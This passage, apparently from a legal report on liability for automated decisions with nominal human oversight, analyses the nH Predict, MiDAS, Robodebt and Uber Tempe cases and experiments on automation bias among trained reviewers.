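Many of these documents must go back to 2017, although UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict only in July 2019. The magistrate judge wanted the patients to be able to compare training, incentives and refusals before and after the company adopted the tool. The order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. A higher refusal rate does not show that the refusals were wrong, since the company may previously have paid for care it was not obliged to cover. Instructions and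 disciplinary records from the same years could help explain the increase.

The staff records are the most important evidence of whether human oversight was a sham. If UnitedHealth rewarded coordinators for matching the projection, or punished them for exceeding it, their evaluations should show it. If coordinators regularly extended stays without consequences, the records would support UnitedHealth. The patients will receive much of the evidence they would have needed for a negligent staffing claim, even though they can no longer bring one.

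The contract claims also limit the evidence the patients can obtain. The magistrate judge refused to order disclosure of documents analysing whether nH Predict complied with generally accepted standards of medical practice. Without those documents or the source code, the patients will struggle to prove that the predictions were inaccurate. They may not need to, because their contract claims concern who made the decision, and the magistrate judge left that question for a later stage.

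### Error rates in Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The software looked for discrepancies in claimants' records and sent questionnaires, often through online accounts the claimants no longer used. It could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The agency then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. The state itself later checked the decisions.

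People often cite an error rate of 93 per cent for MiDAS. The Associated Press (2017) traced this figure to an early state review of 22,427 findings that the computer had made by itself. The agency later reviewed many more cases. Final figures in SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by a Michigan business association, cover 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people:

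| Who resolved the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer raised it | 22,589 | 44% |

The proper comparison is between 85 and 44 per cent, because the 93 per cent figure comes from a smaller, earlier group. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim reversal rate of 47.5 per cent for cases with some staff involvement.

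These figures could help a claimant show but-for causation. Suppose that 85 of every 100 of the computer's suspicions were wrong in both groups, that investigators confirmed all 15 correct ones, and that the state's count left out the people investigators cleared. A reversal rate of 44 per cent then means that investigators also confirmed about 12 wrong accusations and rejected the other 73, or about 86 per cent of the computer's errors. On these assumptions, a person whom the computer wrongly accused could argue that even Michigan's imperfect investigators would probably have cleared them.

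The assumptions may well be false. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. People who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to reach an investigator, and would also have given the investigator better evidence. If the computer sent investigators stronger cases, the investigators may have contributed much less than the comparison suggests. A reversal also does not always mean that the person was honest, because the agency may have lacked enough proof of fraud.

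A 44 per cent reversal rate is still far too high for a process that accused people of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim review identified one cause. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages that employers reported by quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits could appear to have been earning throughout. An investigator who saw only the average would see the same apparent fraud that the computer had flagged. More time would have helped only if the investigator used it to obtain the actual weekly wages.

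### The constitutional claims in Michigan

The workers sued mainly over the lack of a fair procedure. Both the US and Michigan constitutions forbid the state from taking property without due process of law, which usually requires notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it.

One federal lawsuit ended in a settlement that made permanent the changes that followed the end of fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Separately, the state announced in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

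In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, workers sought damages from the agency in the state courts. The agency first argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from when the state took their money, not from when it sent the fraud notices. In 2022 the court ruled four to three that the workers could seek damages directly under the Michigan constitution. The majority reasoned that such a remedy is generally available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or the legislature has provided an adequate alternative.

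The state then settled for $20 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the settlement would return more than the full amount the agency had falsely claimed from these workers, who had waited nearly nine years. Because of the settlement, no court decided after a trial whether MiDAS had violated the workers' rights or what their losses were worth.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, workers sued individual officials and the private companies that had helped to build and run the system. Qualified immunity protects public officials in such cases unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed the due process claim against the officials to continue, because the right to notice and a hearing before losing property was long established. But in 2023 it upheld judgment for the remaining defendants. The workers obtained nothing from the defendants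 in *Cahoo*, although workers harmed by the same software obtained $20 million from the state.

The central complaint in these constitutional claims was that the state took people's money before they could answer the accusation. The claims therefore do not establish how much training or time a reviewer needs. Even a well-resourced investigator might have violated due process by never contacting the worker, and a computer's finding might have satisfied it if the worker had first received proper notice and a fair hearing. The cases do show that a state can be liable for a badly designed procedure without proof that a particular employee was careless.

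### Why the lawyers chose other claims

Negligence law was nearly useless to Cigna's patients because, as Drozd noted, the federal statute ERISA overrides state-law negligence claims for lost insurance benefits. The US Supreme Court had already ruled on related claims, including one against a Cigna company, in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). One patient said she suffered complications after a Cigna nurse refused to extend her hospital stay, and another fell ill after taking a drug in place of the one his doctor had prescribed. Both sued under a Texas law that required health plans to use ordinary care in their decisions. The Court held unanimously that ERISA displaced their claims. Both patients alleged physical injury, so the usual limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss were not what defeated them.

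The California claim survived because ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the rule requiring a health professional to judge medical necessity was such a law. It is aimed at insurers and stops them from offering a lower premium in return for letting software make that judgement.

For UnitedHealth's patients, the Medicare Act had much the same effect as ERISA. To decide a negligence claim, the court would have had to judge whether the insurer behaved reasonably in an area where Medicare already sets the standards, whereas a contract claim required it to decide only whether the company had done what it said it would do.

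In Michigan, the main obstacle was a statute that makes state agencies immune from most tort claims, including negligence, when they carry out governmental functions. The constitutional claim in *Bauserman* avoided that immunity. Negligence would not have been enough for a federal due process claim either, because the Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that a merely negligent act by an official does not deprive anyone of due process. States also cannot be sued for damages under the main federal civil rights statute, so the *Cahoo* workers had to pursue officials and contractors.

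Class actions gave the lawyers another reason to avoid negligence claims. Each patient or worker would have had to prove what a proper review would have decided, which would have differed from case to case. A promise in a standard document, or a procedure that gave nobody a hearing, affects thousands of people in the same way. A court can therefore decide first whether the practice was lawful, though individual loss remains a problem, as Cigna's objections to a class action show.

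These advantages come with drawbacks. A patient who wins under ERISA can usually recover the benefit or change the insurer's practice, but cannot recover damages for an injury the refusal caused. Contract claims also depend on the insurer's own wording. If UnitedHealth revised its documents to promise less, future members might have no contract claim over the same conduct. Cigna has less freedom in California, because the state requires a health professional to make the decision regardless of what the plan says.

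Negligence law still applies when the deployer is treating the patient and not just deciding whether to pay. ERISA generally does not protect a hospital from a malpractice claim just because the patient's insurance comes from an employer. If a hospital discharged a patient based on a predicted length of stay, and had told its doctors not to depart from the prediction, the patient could sue the hospital for the resulting injury.

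## What official inquiries found about Robodebt and the Uber test-car death

Many lawsuits, like the Michigan workers' claim over MiDAS, settle before trial, and managers' emails and memos stay private. An official inquiry can often learn more, because it can compel organisations to produce documents and a settlement can't end it. An Australian Royal Commission investigated Robodebt, a scheme in which the government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

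### How income averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, took people's earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over a period. It compared these averages with the fortnightly earnings people had reported when they claimed. If the two did not match, it asked for an explanation, and anyone who did not supply enough information could receive a demand to repay the supposed overpayment.

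Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her tax record shows $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified rule), the software calculates that she was overpaid $200 each fortnight. She gets a demand to repay $2,600 that she was entitled to keep.

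Averaging income is reliable only for people with steady pay, and many benefit recipients have casual or intermittent work. MiDAS made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

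### The checks that staff no longer made

Before Robodebt, the department's staff reviewed files by hand to find overpayments. From September 2016 an online platform took over, according to the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Recipients now had to explain discrepancies themselves. An abstract of the Commission's report states that the department pursued overpayments going back to 2010–11, so a person might have to find payslips more than five years old.

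Poland kept a counsellor in the process but allowed too little time for the job. Australia went further by leaving the check to the person accused of owing money and treating a failure to answer as if it confirmed the debt. Many recipients were poorly placed to check the figure because they could not see how the department had calculated it, and some were ill or had no reliable access to a computer.

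People who phoned Centrelink to ask how a debt had arisen often got no help. Extracts from a Senate committee's report in barnoldlaw (2022) describe staff who could not explain the debt, told some callers that their information was not on file, and gave others answers that contradicted what Centrelink had said before. Staff who could not explain a debt were also unlikely to notice that it was wrong.

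Some staff saw the problem. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 that officials were putting the proposal forward without testing it. A former Centrelink employee told the Commission that colleagues at one service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair "from day one". According to Riotact (2023), they raised this at staff meetings and were told "in very strong terms" to stop. Other public servants said they had felt silenced, and some resigned.

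Several of these accounts are anonymous, and they cannot show how many employees objected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) nevertheless recommended that the agency genuinely consult front-line staff when it designs a programme, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. It also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

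### What ministers and senior officials knew

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Commission. It obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard over 300 hours of evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its central finding was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Albanese quoted this finding as prime minister on the day of publication, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

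The documents showed that people in government knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, quotes the Commission's account. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes.

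By 3 March the proposal intended for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said the new approach would not change how the department calculated overpayments. The Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

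The Commission thought that ministers should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. The scheme continued for almost three more years, although a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The Commission said that Alan Tudge, then human services minister, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

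The Commission also referred people to other authorities in a sealed chapter. Six were referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which concluded in March 2026 that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not (NACC, 2026). The NACC found that Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. The NACC is an administrative body, and its findings are not criminal convictions.

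### From negligence to misfeasance in the class action

Recipients had started a class action in November 2019, long before the Commission existed. They claimed in negligence for financial loss and distress, and also claimed that the government had been unjustly enriched, meaning it held money it had no right to keep. The government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging, but it did not admit liability. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million in June 2021.

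Murphy considered the negligence claims weak and doubted that the government owed the recipients a duty of care. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that he took account of the social security legislation, the appeals it provides and earlier cases on whether officials owe a duty when they use these powers. The English Court of Appeal had reasoned similarly in *Jones v Department of Employment*. Murphy was only assessing the claimants' prospects, so the court never finally decided whether there was a duty.

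He also called the negligence claims "something of a distraction", because they mostly covered the same losses as unjust enrichment. Unjust enrichment was much easier to prove, because a recipient who had paid an invalid debt did not need to show that anyone had been careless, or what a competent reviewer would have decided. But it could not help people who had received a demand and paid nothing, however much distress the demand caused. By the time of the settlement, the government had already refunded A$707.9 million, so the remaining dispute was largely about interest.

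In 2021 Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two group members relied on this evidence in September 2024 when they sought permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to bring a new claim for misfeasance in public office, a tort that requires an official to have acted unlawfully and to have known of, or been recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm.

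The two sides reached a further settlement in 2025, which Justice Jonathan Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. Of the new money, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for administering the payments and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs.

Beach had to decide whether the settlement was fair and reasonable, not whether officials had committed misfeasance. He said the tort is hard to prove and that a trial would have depended largely on what individual public servants knew. He saw much less difficulty in holding the government liable for their acts, either vicariously as their employer or because a court could treat those acts as the government's own.

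Vicarious liability suited this case better than most cases of sham oversight because the claimants accused five senior officials, including the head of the Department of Human Services and its chief lawyer, and did not need to blame frontline Centrelink staff. A claimant could not sue a private company for misfeasance, which applies only to public officials, but internal warnings would still help prove that the company should have foreseen the harm.

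The settlement also avoids a separate trial of each person's loss. Recipients who paid an averaged debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without further proof, unless they actually owed at least as much as the government collected. Those who did owe that much, and people who paid nothing, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them some loss. Anyone eligible can instead seek an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People close to a recipient who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if the demand materially contributed to the death.

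About 125,000 people had registered by the time of the approval, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions* (2026). Beach estimated in his judgment that they would receive the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. He awarded A$35 million to the company that had helped fund the litigation. Caulfield reported in August that the company was appealing (*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, which the government was never entitled to collect.

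### The last six seconds before the Tempe crash

Robodebt largely removed the human check, whereas Uber kept a person in its test car and relied on her to prevent a collision. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour when Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

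| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will continue along the next lane |
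| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses hard braking |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
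| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

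Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not sound an alarm when the second began. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake that hard just to reduce the impact. The operator was the main protection in an emergency, yet the car gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before the crash.

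The Volvo had its own system for warning drivers and braking automatically, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. But a British research centre repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

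### How Uber supervised its operator

The operator had more training and authority than most reviewers in the earlier cases. She had completed a three-week course that included practice with dummy pedestrians and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She could take control immediately by steering or braking. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

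The operator of the Uber test car streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip and spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

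The NTSB treated the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. This explanation is only partly convincing, because streaming a show is a choice and Uber's policy prohibited using a phone. But Uber had good reason to know that the policy needed enforcement. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company checked videos from cameras facing its operators and found that 18 had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

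Despite this, supervisors rarely looked at the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation, and Uber could not say how often they made random checks. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of this operator before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber had also removed the second operator, who might have noticed the problem. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. A negligence claimant could have cited this as evidence that a second operator was affordable.

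The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment" because her phone had distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle testing.

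This ranking would not decide a negligence claim, because an injury can have several legal causes, and an employer's breach can be one of them. To prove but-for causation, a claimant would still have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the injury. A second person in the car would very likely have noticed a colleague watching television, but the NTSB did not find that this would have prevented the crash. The evidence about Volvo's brakes is stronger because it does not depend on guessing what a person would have seen or said.

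### Who faced the consequences

In March 2019 prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB published its findings on the company's supervision eight months later. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

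Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber on undisclosed terms within two weeks of her death. No civil court therefore decided whether it was negligent to use a single operator, disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or leave the videos unwatched. The operator had the least control over those choices but was the only person convicted, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict, although she was also seriously at fault.

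In Australia, the government bore the financial cost of Robodebt, and the main inquiry criticised ministers and senior officials. Part of the difference from the Uber case is that some Centrelink employees had objected to the scheme and could not stop it, whereas Uber's operator could have stopped the car. The organisations' legal positions also differed. Australia's government had to return the money it had collected without legal authority, whether or not anyone had been careless. Prosecutors would have had to prove that Uber itself had committed an offence to hold it criminally liable.

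### Using an inquiry's findings in court

The NTSB does not decide who is legally at fault, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. A jury hearing a claim by Herzberg's family could not have seen its findings that Uber supervised its operators badly and that the operator caused the crash. This bar is unusual, because American courts can often admit factual findings from other public agencies' investigations unless there is reason to distrust them.

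The ban covers only the board's own report, which contains its conclusions. NTSB regulations treat the factual reports prepared by its investigators separately. Courts can admit those reports, and investigators can give evidence about what they observed. The public file on the Tempe crash includes separate factual reports on the car's software, the camera recordings and Uber's operations. A claimant could therefore prove that Uber had switched from two operators to one, and could hire an expert to explain why this was dangerous. The claimant could also demand the original training records and videos from Uber.

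When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the person driving looked away for several seconds. American evidence rules generally prevent claimants from using such improvements to prove negligence, since organisations might otherwise hesitate to make them. Claimants can still use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

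Australia has no equivalent ban covering the Robodebt report, but the report would not by itself have proved the claimants' case at trial. Beach noted that it consisted of hearsay and opinion. He could refer to it when deciding whether to approve the settlement, but a trial judge would have had to apply the ordinary rules of evidence. Australian law also generally prevents anyone from using a witness's testimony to a federal Royal Commission against that witness in court. English courts are more flexible. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed a family suing over a fatal flight to rely on the official accident report, and left its weight to the trial judge.

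An inquiry's underlying documents are usually more useful to a claimant than its conclusions. An internal legal warning from 2014 can help to prove what officials knew, whatever the commissioner concluded. But they may appear too late. The Robodebt claimants could return to court after settling because a judge had to approve their class action settlement, which gave them an order to appeal. A family that settles privately usually has no such order to challenge, even if an inquiry later shows that its claim was much stronger than it knew.

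## What experiments show about training, time and authority

No court decided whether a better-supervised operator would have braked in time to save Elaine Herzberg. Experiments can help with such questions because researchers plant errors and compare how people perform under different conditions. The results show what a deployer should have foreseen and help to estimate how many errors a better-resourced operator would have caught. A finding that helps a claimant prove breach may therefore make causation harder to prove.

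### What deployers could have known, and when

Researchers have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review in which clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, and a 2017 analysis in which faulty software made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

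Green (2022) applied this research to government. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of public agencies' algorithms and argued that people generally cannot do what such policies require. The European Commission had already named automation bias in its draft AI Act of April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

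A court asks what the deployer should have known at the time, so the dates of the research matter. In 2014, when Poland introduced its profiling tool, a hospital buying diagnostic software should probably have known of the 2010 and 2012 reviews, but a court might have excused a job centre that did not. An organisation that has set up a review team since 2021 has much less excuse, at least in Europe. Laux and Ruschemeier note that deployers control several of the causes psychologists have identified, including workload and the work environment. The research therefore strongly favours claimants on foreseeability.

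### Training against wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored an average of 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, from reviewers who did not know which doctors had received the errors. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects consistent with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7.

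A substantial risk remained after the doctors had taken the course, which weakens the defence of a deployer that relies on training certificates alone. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because all of the doctors had taken it.

The trial also provides some evidence on causation. Across all six cases, doctors who saw only correct recommendations put the right diagnosis first 90.5 per cent of the time, against 76.1 per cent for doctors who saw wrong recommendations in three of the cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, the doctors' accuracy on them was roughly 54 to 62 per cent. A trained doctor with about twelve minutes per case would then have reached the right diagnosis more often than not, despite the wrong advice. A patient whose doctor had only thirty seconds could cite that estimate as evidence of causation, but the trial was small, and its margin of error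 is wide enough that the true figure could be below half.

The same team then tested whether better information would help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

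A claimant could propose such a display as a specific precaution under Hand's formula, since it costs little and has some evidence behind it. But the benefit may be small, and the trial cannot separate the traffic light's effect from the accuracy figure's. The light also will not warn the doctor when the other models make the same mistake.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied people with a longer and broader education. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer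 in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

West Point teaches its students about AI, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this caused the difference. They could not assign people to the academy at random, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they may have had better reason to trust their own judgement.

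### Experience in the job

Article 26 of the AI Act distinguishes competence from training, and experiments in radiology suggest that competence matters a lot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80 per cent of the time.

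In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable when working alone but only 23 per cent when they saw the false finding. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that seniority was strongly protective among 20 radiology residents, though they read written descriptions instead of images.

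The table uses the earlier formula to calculate the share of missed errors that a proper review would have caught. If a claimant has only averages to rely on, that share must exceed half. For the brain scans, the table counts any rating other than "unremarkable" as an error.

| Comparison | Errors by the first group | Errors by the second group | Share of errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 80.2% | 54.5% | 32% |
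| Inexperienced and very experienced readers, brain scans | 76.7% | 36.7% | 52% |
| The public and West Point cadets, aircraft | 9.0% | 3.9% | 57% |

The mammogram study favours the deployer, because replacing a novice with a very experienced radiologist would have avoided only a third of the errors. The other two results are just over half, but neither is secure. The brain-scan figure comes from 30 readings per group, and one more error by the experienced readers would have brought it below half. All three comparisons are also between different people, so they cannot show that training a deployer's existing staff would have achieved the same improvement.

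### Time to check

Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure among qualified staff. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. In each session, half the images had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, although practice may explain part of the improvement because the AI session always came second.

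The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the proportion of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test. In about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, a participant who had been correct without the AI followed its wrong prediction and became incorrect. This is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the chance of being misled by a wrong prediction was higher than 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it made participants rely more on the AI and moved the mistaken estimates further from the true proportion.

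The experts usually moved only part of the way towards the AI's number. Psychologists measure this movement with the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues, using a related statistical model, found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and that time pressure increased its influence.

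Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 30 per cent, the AI wrongly predicts 14 per cent, and the weight is 0.5. The final estimate is 22 per cent, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. A log would show that the pathologist had disagreed with the software, even though the software caused the mistake.

These results give limited support to a claim based only on lack of time. If a decision depends on a threshold, a deployer can argue that the expert would have crossed it just as often without the time limit. A claimant has a stronger case when the size of the error matters, as it does with a drug dose.

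Other experiments have found different effects of extra time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes one by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were better at departing from a wrong prediction. In another, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and extra time made them more likely to accept it. The second result is not necessarily a reason to deny people time, because it is sensible to accept good advice after thinking about it.

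Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* supports Mayrhofer's point about the order of the work. It reports an experiment in which even doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. A claimant could argue that the deployer should have hidden the output until the operator had recorded an opinion. The software change would be cheap, but operators would need enough time to form an opinion, so a deployer that allows 20 seconds per file would have to employ more staff or review fewer files.

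In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure whether more time would have improved accuracy, but they suggest that overloaded operators have to ration their attention. A careful deployer would decide which cases most need checking and tell the operators.

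### Freedom to disagree

None of these experiments let operators overrule a system and then penalised some of them for doing so. The closest evidence is a randomised experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Polish counsellors also had extra work, because they had to type a justification for each override, so the experiment supports the claim that this requirement suppressed overrides. It did not test the counsellors' other worry, that a manager or the ministry would question them.

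Reviews of the field reach similar conclusions but do not test them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that organisations encourage over-reliance when they treat an AI system as authoritative, because this signals to staff that checking is impossible or unnecessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can create an illusion of control when people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

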